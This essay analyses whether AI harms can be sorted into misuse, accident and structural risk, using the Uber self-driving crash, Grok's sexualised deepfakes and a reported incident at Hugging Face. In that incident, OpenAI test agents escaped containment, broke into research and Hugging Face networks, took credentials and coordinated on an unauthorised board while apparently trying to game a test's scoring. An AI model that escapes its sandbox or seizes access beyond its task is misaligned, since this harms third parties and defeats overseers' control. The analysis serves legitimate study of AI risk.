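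The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

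The software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from her. Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object), and at that rate a car doing 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Braking immediately at full force might therefore have saved her, or at least made the impact much slower.

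Instead, the software did nothing for a second. Uber had built in this delay so that the software could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within Uber's braking limit. Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to soften a collision, so it sounded an alarm, began to slow gently, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

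The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but according to its records, she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes.

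Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Fortune (2019) reported that the unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The unit could have checked recordings of its operators at work, but the NTSB found that it rarely did.

| What happened | Malice, error or incentive | Likely result of changing it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
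| Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk | Error | No collision |
| The software discarded her earlier positions | Error | Uber said its revised software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact |
| Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking | Error, perhaps incentive | No collision in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three |
| The software delayed braking for a second | Error, perhaps incentive | A slower impact, or none |
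| The operator watched her phone | Error | Probably enough time to avoid Herzberg or slow down |
| Uber cut the crew and rarely checked on operators | Error, perhaps incentive | Unclear, though a second person might have seen her |
| Arizona let companies test cars without reviewing their safety plans | Error | Unclear |

Volvo's simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well its brakes would have performed. Even so, several of these changes would each have had a good chance of saving Herzberg on their own.

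None of the people in the table meant to hurt her. The crash is an accident by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, because the car did not behave as Uber intended. It could also be misuse in their broad sense, if watching television while in charge of an experimental car is an unethical way to use AI. The case for a structural cause depends on why Uber made its choices.

### Did competition switch off the brakes?

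Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as their example of how incentives cause accidents. They wrote that engineers had turned off the emergency brake for fear that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

The NTSB's report came out nine months later and supports only part of this. Volvo's emergency braking was indeed off whenever Uber's software was driving. But both companies gave technical reasons, saying that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber said it added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. This concern is close to the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe,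 but it is also about safety. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, and needless hard braking makes such crashes more likely.

The NTSB's findings don't mention competitors or the chief executive. The motive may still be real, since a company has little reason to volunteer it to investigators. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving, so it could overcome the technical obstacle when it had a strong enough reason. That suggests safety had been a low priority, but we can't tell from it whether the cause was competition, the chief executive or carelessness.

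*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* repeats the claim about competitors and adds its own mistake by saying that the crash killed a passenger. The difference matters because a passenger would have chosen to get into the car, whereas Herzberg had no part in the test and nothing to gain from it. The post lists the crash as a risk with structural causes and says that "accident" also describes it well. A commenter objected that the crash was not an accident, because the engineers had chosen to put looking good ahead of safety. The author mostly agreed, and replied that harm often comes from a complicated mixture of malintent, incompetence and incentives. If the NTSB is right about the engineers' reasons, the commenter's charge is too harsh.

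Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 prosecutors said they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The NTSB also named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor safety culture contributing to it. But it addressed its six recommendations to Uber, the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona and an association of state officials. If Uber had only replaced the operator, the next one would still have been alone in the car and just as tempted to look at a phone.

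### The images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot on X, formerly Twitter. Its developer, xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them were of children, or one every 41 seconds.

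Some users clearly meant harm. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes a lawsuit in which three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers turned one girl's school yearbook and homecoming photographs into illegal sexual material. Other users may have seen their requests as a joke. Musk himself asked Grok to put him in a bikini, which harmed nobody.

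The but-for test gives different answers depending on whether the event is a single picture or all 3 million. The user who asked for a picture is a decisive cause of it, because without him his victim would have been spared, but removing any one user would have made almost no difference to the total. A block on undressing real people would have prevented most of the pictures. Apps for making such images already existed, but Grok brought that ability to a huge social network, where anyone could use it on a stranger's photograph and publish the result at once.

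Canada's privacy commissioner has made an official finding about that missing block. The companies launched the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy, and broke federal law, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The law firm MLT Aikins notes that they finished their privacy assessment in March 2026, eight months after the tool's launch. The commissioner advised X to suspend the tool but cannot force it to. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that the companies disputed his findings and said they had already removed illegal content and restricted what users could do.

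The abuse seems to have been foreseeable. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General called the users' behaviour "all too predictable" when it announced a letter that dozens of other attorneys general had joined. The users still committed the abuse, but its predictability makes the company's failure to prepare for it a much worse error.

*Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) reports X's defence that users deliberately broke its terms. If the company wanted Grok to refuse such requests, Grok behaved in a way its makers did not intend, and the images are an accident as well as misuse. Virginia alleges instead that Musk's companies released the product intentionally and saw a chance to profit from it. If that is true, there was no accident, and both the users and the company misused AI.

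### Was xAI under commercial pressure?

Most of the evidence that it was is in Virginia's complaint, filed in November 2026 alongside a similar one from Oregon. The state says that xAI was behind its rivals in market share in 2025, and that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the limits on what images Grok could generate. The company then introduced a "spicy mode" for producing nudity. Before the launch, its safety team reportedly had two or three people. When the public protested in January, X restricted image editing on the network to paying subscribers, and its revenue from mobile in-app purchases rose by 18 per cent in a day.

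No court has yet tested these allegations. The jump in revenue also came after most of the harm, so it shows that the images could make money but not that xAI released the tool for that reason. The Canadian news release describes missing safeguards and too little forethought, which sounds more like a mistake than a response to incentives. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had not reached even a provisional view on X by October 2026, and the European Commission's investigation was still open in December.

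If the allegations are true, competition is part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because xAI's rivals were in the same market and, by Virginia's own account, had much larger safety teams. A company that has fallen behind may have more reason to gamble than the leaders do, since it has less to lose and needs to stand out. But xAI could have prevented most of the 3 million images by resisting that incentive on its own. In the earlier example, none of the ten firms that skipped a safety check could have prevented much harm by acting alone.

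The law also failed to prevent the harm. A European ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in December 2026 and changes the incentives for every developer at once. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe lacked rules. Large platforms already had to assess the risks of their services each year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. If she is right, a regulator could have changed xAI's incentives by enforcing the existing law before the first image appeared.

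### The break-in at Hugging Face

No user asked for the harm in the third event. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models were meant to be isolated from the internet, but they got around the barriers and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

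OpenAI made several errors before the break-in. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour first appeared in May, more than two months before the July break-in. If OpenAI had stopped the tests then, the break-in would probably not have happened. According to the company's technical report, the safeguards it uses on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Those safeguards might not have stopped the attack, but they were evidently better at detecting it than the ones OpenAI was using.

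Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI did not realize it was responsible for the attack until it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

Switching off one badly behaved agent would not have helped much, because many were involved. METR, a research group that investigated the incident with Redwood Research, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, passing messages to one another on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. It made more sense to change the conditions under which all the agents worked.

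### Can an AI system have malintent?

OpenAI said early on that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune wrote that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Neither explanation suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

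So the agents had no malintent in the strict sense, but the break-in was a means to an end, whereas the loss of privacy was a side effect for the council of Dunwoody. A burglar who smashes a window to reach some jewellery does so on purpose, even though he has nothing against the window. American law treats human hackers the same way. Someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and takes information can be guilty without wishing its owner any harm.

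Whether a program does anything on purpose is a harder question, but we can leave much of it open. Saying that the agents aimed at a good test result may mean only that when one approach failed, they kept trying others to get that result. This describes their behaviour well enough to predict it, without implying feelings or ill will. The evidence for such aims is what the agents did and what they wrote while working, though an AI model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what produced its behaviour.

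Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definitions give a clear answer even if none of this is settled. The break-in wasn't misuse, because nobody used the agents to attack Hugging Face. It was an accident because OpenAI didn't intend the attack, and it would have been one even if the agents had wanted revenge. An analyst who treats any malintent as a sign of misuse, even the agents' own, would have to call such an attack misuse though nobody had misused the agents. It seems better to reserve "malintent" for people.

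The agents' aims still matter for deciding what to do next. The cleaning robot in the 2016 paper on accidents switches off its own vision to get a reward, and its designers can fix it by rewarding something else. If OpenAI's agents were trying to get a score, similar changes to their training might work. A system that aimed to hurt people would need different treatment, because it would remain dangerous when no score was at stake.

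Whether Shah and colleagues would call the break-in misalignment or a mistake depends on what the agents knew. Fortune wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The agents did get around OpenAI's containment barriers, which is some evidence that they knew they weren't supposed to leave. But a program can treat a barrier as part of the puzzle, particularly in a test of getting past defences.

### Was OpenAI moving too fast?

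The published reports cover OpenAI's safeguards in much more detail than the reasons those safeguards were weak. The company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. It plans to protect its research network better, monitor what its models write as they reason, train them differently and coordinate its response to incidents centrally. It can take all these steps alone, as one would expect if the causes lay inside the company.

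That is weak evidence against a structural cause, though, because a company that investigates itself will naturally look for things it can fix. Axios asked whether safeguards at AI companies can keep pace with models that are getting better at finding security flaws. If developers build such models quickly because their rivals do, competition helps explain why the barriers were too weak. But a company with no competitors could also ignore a warning.

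METR and Redwood Research were in a better position to say, but Fortune (2026) reported when their analysis appeared in August that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates leave out May and June, when staff at OpenAI could have acted on the warnings but didn't. To call the break-in structural, one would need to know whether staff were short of time, afraid of delaying a release or inattentive, and outsiders have not had the chance to find out.

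### Why one label hides the others

The three labels describe different parts of a chain of causes. "Misuse" describes what the Grok users did, "accident" describes what the Uber car and OpenAI's agents did, and "structural" describes the pressures on the companies that built these systems. One chain can contain all three. The Grok images are the most likely example, if X is telling the truth about what it wanted Grok to refuse and Virginia is right about the pressure to catch up. The Uber crash and the Hugging Face break-in were clearly accidents and may also have had structural causes, but neither seems to have involved misuse, because nobody involved seems to have wished anyone harm.

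The but-for test can't divide a harm between the labels by percentage, to show, say, that the Uber crash was 60 per cent accident and 40 per cent structural. Volvo's brakes would have prevented the collision in 85 per cent of the simulations, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented it too, so those two causes alone account for well over 100 per cent of one death. The test has the opposite problem with Grok's users, because each one alone accounts for almost none of the 3 million images, though together they asked for all of them.

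People tend to pick the label that suits what they can do about the harm. Prosecutors need a defendant, so they treated the Uber crash as one operator's crime. The NTSB, which can recommend changes but can't punish anyone, looked at the whole chain of events. Computer Weekly wrote that Ofcom was investigating after "misuse of the Grok AI chatbot", which suggests the users were responsible, although Ofcom was investigating X. OpenAI's first announcement of the break-in called it a security incident, which makes it sound like an ordinary security failure, while Willison called it an accidental attack.

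The structural link is the easiest to lose in this way. Cars and chatbots keep records of what they do, and a camera filmed the Uber operator looking down, but nothing similar records an engineer's worry about a competitor. In each of these cases, the evidence of pressure is weaker than the rest. It comes from early reports about Uber, from a plaintiff's complaint about xAI, and at OpenAI from a period that the independent reviewers did not examine. An analyst who sorts events by their best-documented cause will therefore find plenty of accidents and misuse and very little structural harm, whether or not structural harm is actually rare.

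## Does any definition of structural risk draw a clean line?

To find out whether structural harm is rare, analysts first need to agree on which harms to count. AI researchers have used the term in at least four ways:

1. The remainder: a harm is structural if it involves neither malintent nor incompetence.
2. The counterfactual: a harm is structural if it comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it.
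3. The main cause: a harm is structural if it is due mostly to incentives.
4. The perspective: "structural" is not a kind of risk but a way of examining any risk, by looking at the incentives behind it.

The counterfactual definition comes from Google DeepMind. The other three appear in the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* or its comments. Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, wrote the post with Whittlestone and published it on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2022.

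A clean definition would classify nearly every case and separate structural harms from misuse and accidents. It should also cover the standard examples, such as the ten firms that skip a safety check.

### Whatever is left over

The remainder definition excludes any harm that involves malintent or incompetence, so it separates structural risks from misuse and accidents only if analysts agree on what those two words cover. They can disagree, as the examples of the chairman and the reckless developer showed. Even if they agreed, the definition would include harms that have nothing to do with structure.

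The careful developer's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose because of a drug interaction that no doctor had discovered. He meant no harm and made no avoidable error, so the harm falls in the remainder and counts as structural. But no incentive led him to cause it, and a charity with no competitors could have released the same chatbot. The harm is also an accident by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, so the remainder overlaps with accidents.

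The definition also leaves out many harms that incentives cause. Competition can bankrupt careful firms until only careless ones remain, or it can lead managers who used to worry about safety to stop worrying. Either way, the definition excludes the resulting harm because it involves carelessness, and stronger competitive pressure makes such faults more likely.

### From "need not" to "never"

Clarke and Whittlestone end their list of examples with nuclear instability, the erosion of privacy and monopoly. They write that these three "need not involve any malintent or incompetence", and add in brackets that they are therefore "disjoint from misuse and structural risks". They must have meant "misuse and accident risks", since structural risks can't be disjoint from themselves. The Forum's copy of the post still has the error.

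The corrected sentence is still wrong. A death need not involve murder, but this shows only that murder doesn't account for every death, not that no deaths are murders. Similarly, if some monopolies arise without malice or error, then misuse and accident don't cover every case. Other monopolies may still be the work of people who set out to exclude their rivals. Surveillance led to a loss of privacy both when Dunwoody's council bought cameras to reduce crime and when Braselton's police chief used the same kind of camera to stalk a woman.

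The post's conclusion about stories in which AI systems gradually gain control of the future fails for the same reason. A general could hand decisions to AI in order to seize power, and the same loss of control might follow.

A footnote in the post makes the weaker claim that some specific risks are neither accidents nor malicious use, which could well be true. Replacing "so they are disjoint" with "so some cases fall outside both" would therefore fix the mistake. The corrected sentence supports the view that misuse and accidents don't cover every risk, but it gives no reason to think that the categories can be separated.

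### What if one person had acted differently?

Shah and colleagues' counterfactual definition avoids questions about motive and skill. It uses the but-for test, which normally identifies a factor as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Under this definition, a harm counts as structural if no single factor passes that test.

A factor can fail the but-for test and still be a cause. Suppose two hackers independently use AI to attack the same power station on the same night, and either attack alone would have shut it down. The blackout resulted entirely from two crimes, but no change to one person's behavior would have prevented it, because the other attack would still have shut the station down.

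The Supreme Court of Minnesota faced this problem in 1920, in a case about a fire that a railway engine had allegedly started. The fire had merged with other fires and burned a man's property. The court held that the railway could be liable even if the other fires would have destroyed the property anyway. Otherwise, two people who each started a fire big enough to destroy the property could both avoid liability by blaming each other.

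Shah's team could answer that their definition covers only harms from "multi-agent dynamics", and that two strangers don't qualify. But if the two hackers belong to one gang, and the second is waiting to attack if the first fails, they do interact, and stopping either one alone would still not save the power station. To exclude the gang, Shah's team would need to specify which dynamics count, and their paper doesn't do so.

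A better test is whether the harm would still have happened if everyone involved had been competent and well-meaning but had faced the same incentives. The power station would have been safe, but the ten firms would still have skipped their safety check. This test classifies both cases correctly, but it allows the categories to overlap. Suppose two shopkeepers secretly agree to use pricing software to overcharge, when the software would have learned to charge the same prices without their agreement. They are misusing AI, but the harm is also structural, because customers would have suffered the same harm from honest shopkeepers.

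DeepMind's wording also excludes too much, because one person can be very powerful. A single regulator could have made all ten firms run the check by fining those that skipped it. If the regulator counts as one of the people whose behaviour might change, the standard example of a structural harm doesn't count as structural. The harm in the market with room for only one firm doesn't count either, since the monopolist could lower its price. But replacing its manager with another competent one probably wouldn't change the price, because the new manager would have the same reason to charge 50 above cost. The classification therefore depends on whether we imagine the same person behaving differently or a different person in the same job.

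Shah and colleagues describe structural risks in two other ways in the same paper. A figure describes them as harms for which "no single agent is at fault". A later chapter describes them as harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that last long enough that people could in principle counteract them. The time condition is meant to separate structural risks from mistakes, which the paper confines to short sequences of outputs.

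These descriptions pick out different harms. If two governments frightened each other into a nuclear war within an hour, perhaps no single person could have prevented it by acting differently, but there would also be no long period in which to act. The later chapter's examples include AI making dictatorships more stable, which a dictator would intend. This looseness would matter a great deal to someone using the definition to count structural risks, but it matters less for DeepMind's purpose of grouping risks by remedy.

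### Harm that is mostly due to incentives

Clarke considered the main-cause definition in a reply to Krueger, who had objected to how the post described the Uber crash. Under this definition, a harm is an accident if it is mostly due to incompetence, misuse if it is mostly due to malintent, and structural if it is mostly due to incentives. But Clarke thought it "pretty unclear what 'mostly' means" and felt the exercise was unnecessary and confusing.

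"Mostly" could mean more than half or more than any other cause. If malintent contributed 40 per cent to a harm, and incompetence and incentives 30 per cent each, the harm would fit no category on the first reading and would be misuse on the second. Choosing the second reading is an easy way to remove the ambiguity, and it would give nearly every harm exactly one label, as long as analysts could work out the percentages.

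The but-for test can't supply them, since the shares it gives may add up to far more than 100. Economists have a method that always adds up correctly, called the Shapley value after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one contributes. Suppose the chance that a company's test car will crash this year depends on whether the company is under commercial pressure and whether its staff are careless:

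| | Careful staff | Careless staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pressure | 0% | 1% |
| Pressure | 2% | 10% |

Adding pressure first raises the chance of a crash by 2 percentage points. Adding it after carelessness raises the chance from 1 to 10 per cent, or by 9 points. The average is 5.5 points out of 10, so pressure accounts for 55 per cent of the risk, and a crash would count as mostly structural.

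Now suppose the carelessness involved two people, an engineer who wrote faulty code and a tester who should have caught it. If either had been careful, the other's carelessness would have made no difference. With three causes, there are six possible orders. Pressure adds 2 points when it comes first or second and 9 when it comes last, for an average of 4.3. Its share falls to 43 per cent, and the two careless employees account for the other 57. The crash now counts as mostly an accident, although the company, the car and the chance of a crash are the same as before.

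An analyst could prevent this by treating all carelessness as a single cause, but the answer would still depend on what "no pressure" means. It might mean that a company has no competitors, that its competitors are friendly, or that its investors don't mind waiting ten years for a profit, and pressure's share would be different in each case. The percentages in the table are also invented. Nobody could fill it in for a real company without knowing how the company would have behaved in circumstances that never occurred.

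Clarke and Whittlestone's post offers a looser definition, in which structural risks are those where structural causes are especially important. They warn that this category would have vague boundaries, and it would leave many mixed cases unsettled.

### A way of looking at any risk

In their post, Clarke and Whittlestone mainly propose to stop treating structural risk as a category. They say it then makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural. They would instead ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing the incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures.

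This fits the three labels better than sorting harms among them does, because they describe different things: a user's conduct and motives, a system's behaviour, and the environment that people act in. Sorting harms this way is like dividing a library into novels, long books and books in French. *Les Misérables* fits all three categories, and a short English cookbook fits none. More precise definitions of "long" and "French" wouldn't stop the categories from overlapping or leaving books out.

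Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, so researchers could in principle find it by examining the system. To assess misuse or structural risk, they say, researchers would have to look at where and how people deploy it. Two analysts studying the same event could therefore both be right if one found misalignment and the other found structural pressure.

But a perspective can't be used to sort out which risks are structural, as Clarke and Whittlestone accept. They still find it useful to single out AI risks with structural causes and "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, such as nuclear war. These two groups match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions, and both overlap with misuse and accident. Clarke and Whittlestone's example of a criminal getting hold of a dangerous technology that AI helped to develop belongs to the second group and plainly involves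 malice.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) builds on these two groups and adds feedback loops, in which AI changes society and society then changes AI. It defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI in society, including chains of events, incentives and unequal power. This definition is so broad that the structural risks include using AI to design a biological weapon, a standard example of misuse. Kilian acknowledges that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and that it is hard to tell whether the technology or the social structure came first.

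That may be a good description of how AI affects society, but "structural" is a poor label for sorting risks if nearly every risk qualifies. It would apply to both the ten firms and a lone criminal. The perspective still lets us distinguish those cases by how much structural causes matter in each.

### Boiling water and the only A

Ross (2023) describes a similar dispute among philosophers of social science over whether individuals or social structures should have priority in explaining events, and says it affects how people understand health, economic and behavioural patterns. If the two kinds of explanation don't compete, neither needs priority, and a harm may have both a full individual explanation and a full structural one.

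Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended this view in 1992. One of their examples is a sealed glass flask that cracks when someone heats the water inside. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack, but if it had missed, another would soon have done the same, because the water was boiling. So we can explain the crack by describing that molecule or by saying that the water boiled. The boiling made it nearly certain that some molecule would crack the glass, but it didn't exert a separate force in addition to the molecules' impacts.

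They call this a program explanation, because a computer program likewise ensures a result while the circuits do the physical work. According to *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023), they prefer this account of how social structures explain events. On their view, a rise in unemployment can explain a rise in burglary by making it likely that somebody will turn to theft, even though particular people commit the burglaries.

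Sally Haslanger, in a 2016 paper on social explanation, uses an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides to give only one A, and Mary gets it because she wrote the best essay. But the teacher's rule explains why only one student got an A, and only one would have even if everyone had written brilliantly. The rule sets the available positions, and facts about the students explain who ends up in which. Similarly, if a market rewards only the first company to release a product, the reward may explain why some company cut its tests short, while the character of one company's managers explains why that company did.

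These accounts help show what is wrong with two of the definitions. The main-cause definition may require a comparison that makes little sense, like asking whether the flask cracked mostly because of the boiling or mostly because of the molecule. The counterfactual definition has the opposite problem. Removing the molecule would not have saved the flask, but the molecule still broke it. So a harm that no single change would have prevented can still be somebody's deliberate act. For example, a burglar acts deliberately and is responsible for the burglary even when unemployment is high.

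Some philosophers object that if the molecule did all the physical work, the boiling didn't cause anything. *Macrostructural explanation in the social sciences* (2024) uses the history of quantitative sociology to criticise both the idea that structures "program" for outcomes and the idea, closer to Haslanger's, that they constrain what individuals can do. These objections concern how structures explain, so they don't imply that an analyst must choose between blaming a person and explaining the pressure that person was under.

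A structural explanation can still be false. The boiling explains the crack only if another molecule would have broken the glass. Likewise, Uber's decision to put one person in each car explains the crash only if many other operators would also have stopped watching the road. If this operator was unusually careless, the explanation is much weaker. Uber had recordings of her colleagues that could have helped to settle this, but rarely looked at them. The answer would probably have been a matter of degree, since the share of operators who would have looked away could have been perhaps anywhere from one in ten to nine in ten.

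### Four definitions and five cases

The table applies the definitions to the two proposed examples of structural harm and the three events that investigators have studied. The first row is the market with room for only one firm, and the second is the growth of the American number-plate network.

| Case | Neither malintent nor incompetence | No single change would have prevented it | Mostly due to incentives | What the perspective highlights |
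| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monopoly | Yes | No, because the monopolist could lower its price | Yes | Fixed costs that keep rivals out |
| Surveillance | Partly, because legislators and councils made errors | Probably, because towns could use another supplier | Probably | Cheap searches and shared data |
| Uber crash | No, because of several errors | No, because Volvo's brakes would probably have prevented it | Unproven | Pressure to make the car look good |
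| Grok images | No, because some users meant harm | No, because a block would have prevented most of them | Unproven | Pressure to catch up with rivals |
| Hugging Face break-in | No, because OpenAI missed warnings | No, because OpenAI could have stopped the tests | Unknown | Pressure to develop models quickly |

The remainder and counterfactual definitions disagree about monopoly, which should be one of the easiest cases. They agree about the three events, but only because each event involved a fault and a single change could have prevented most or all of the harm. Neither fact shows that incentives were unimportant. Even if commercial pressure caused every error at Uber, neither definition would count the crash as structural.

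The answers in the third column are uncertain partly because investigators learned so little about motives. Better evidence might change "unproven" to "yes" or "no" for some events, but the Uber crash could remain doubtful even if investigators knew every engineer's motives, because an analyst would still have to weigh pressure against carelessness. The fourth column can help an investigator, but it can't be used to sort the cases because every case has an entry.

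One way to draw a clean line would be to combine the stricter conditions. A harm would be structural only if nobody intended it, nobody made a mistake, every AI system worked as intended, and other competent people under the same incentives would also have caused it. This definition would exclude the careful developer's bad luck, the two hackers and the conspiring shopkeepers. Some cases would still be borderline, because competence comes in degrees, but no structural harm could also be an accident or malicious misuse.

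The only case in the table that clearly meets the definition is the monopoly, which is an economist's hypothetical market. The definition would also exclude a developer that skips its safety tests to keep up with a rival and then loses control of its system, because the system would not be working as intended. That kind of race is one of the main reasons people began to talk about structural risk.

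## How consistently do people sort real AI risks by cause?

An imperfect definition can still work in practice if people who apply it separately usually give the same answers. In the studies that come closest to testing this, coders read descriptions of AI risks or incidents and label each one by intent, type of failure or kind of harm, rather than as misuse, accident or structural risk.

### 1,725 risks and their intent

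Peter Slattery of MIT and nine co-authors collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks for *The AI risk repository* (Patterns, 2026). They labelled the risks by what causes them (a human, an AI system or "other"), when they arise and whether they are intentional. A risk is intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the harm is unexpected. A third label, "other", covers risks that could arise either way and those whose source doesn't make the intent clear. Of the 1,480 risks with enough detail to label, 35 per cent were intentional, 35 per cent unintentional and 30 per cent other.

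These figures shouldn't be read as 35 per cent misuse and 35 per cent accidents, because the definition of intentional harm includes harm that is expected but not wanted. By this definition, a company that knows its AI companion will make some users lose sleep would cause that harm intentionally. The intent can also belong to the AI system. For the risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals against human ones, the researchers labelled 52 per cent of the entries intentional and 14 per cent unintentional. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call most of these accidents, because the makers didn't intend the behaviour.

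Combining the labels for intent and for who causes the harm gives a better estimate. Humans intentionally cause the harm in about 23 per cent of the entries, and AI systems unintentionally cause it in about 20 per cent. The standard cases of misuse and accident therefore make up less than half of the collection. The rest includes human mistakes, AI systems that cause harm on purpose, and many risks whose sources were unclear about intent, so it isn't all structural.

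Of the about 60 entries under concentration of power, the heading that covers monopoly, 35 per cent are coded as intentional, 33 per cent as unintentional and 31 per cent as other. The gap between the first two figures is only one or two entries. This nearly even split doesn't tell us whether two people would disagree about the same monopoly, because the coders recorded how each source described the risk and tried not to infer intent themselves. One source might describe a company that shuts out its rivals and another a market with room for only one firm, and both could be right.

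Surveillance appears under more than one heading. *The AI risk repository* groups "malicious surveillance" with disinformation under malicious actors, where 89 per cent of the entries are intentional and none is unintentional. A separate heading covers loss of privacy when a system obtains, leaks or infers sensitive information, and there 13 per cent are intentional and 55 per cent unintentional. The word "malicious" in the first heading's description makes a high share of intentional entries likely from the start, so that share is weak evidence that surveillance is almost always deliberate. A coder filing the cameras in Dunwoody would have to judge the council's motives to record what kind of harm the cameras do.

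An early version of the researchers' labels included one that was closer to structural risk. Coders could mark the intent behind a risk as "environmental" if the harm had no intentional actor, for example if AI might have unexpected negative effects because of complexity. The coders found that they used this label only to show that there was no actor, and that "unintentional" would have fitted those risks too. They also found "cause" too broad to apply and proposed asking about the "actor" instead. These changes made the labels simpler, but the final version has no label for incentives or circumstances. Among entries about competition between developers or states, the coders attributed 65 per cent to humans.

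One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. The researchers say they have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels, so their figures don't measure how consistently people sort risks.

### Agreement beyond chance

The researchers did test whether two of them would choose the same articles for their review, and the two agreed on 21 of 23 (91 per cent). This is weak evidence of consistent judgement, because only about one article in a hundred passed this stage of screening. Two people who rejected every article unread would have agreed on all 23.

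Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this problem:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders sort the same 100 incidents. Each calls 40 of them misuse, 40 accidents and 20 structural, and they agree on 70. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen misuse for 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, of the incidents, accident for another 0.16 and structural for 0.04. They would therefore have agreed on 0.36 of the incidents by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.53.

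This figure doesn't show where the coders disagreed. They might have sorted the incidents like this:

| | Second coder: misuse | Second coder: accident | Second coder: structural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: misuse | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| First coder: accident | 1 | 32 | 7 |
| First coder: structural | 7 | 7 | 6 |

These two coders distinguished misuse from accidents very consistently, agreeing on 64 of the 66 incidents that neither called structural. But they agreed that an incident was structural only 6 times, when chance alone would have produced 4. Their kappa for structural versus non-structural incidents would have been 0.125. A middling score for a whole set of categories can therefore hide agreement barely better than chance on one of them.

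### Kinds of harm and kinds of failure

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children. Two of the researchers labelled the incidents separately, then settled their differences by discussion. The team measured agreement before the discussion using a random sample of 150 incidents and Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

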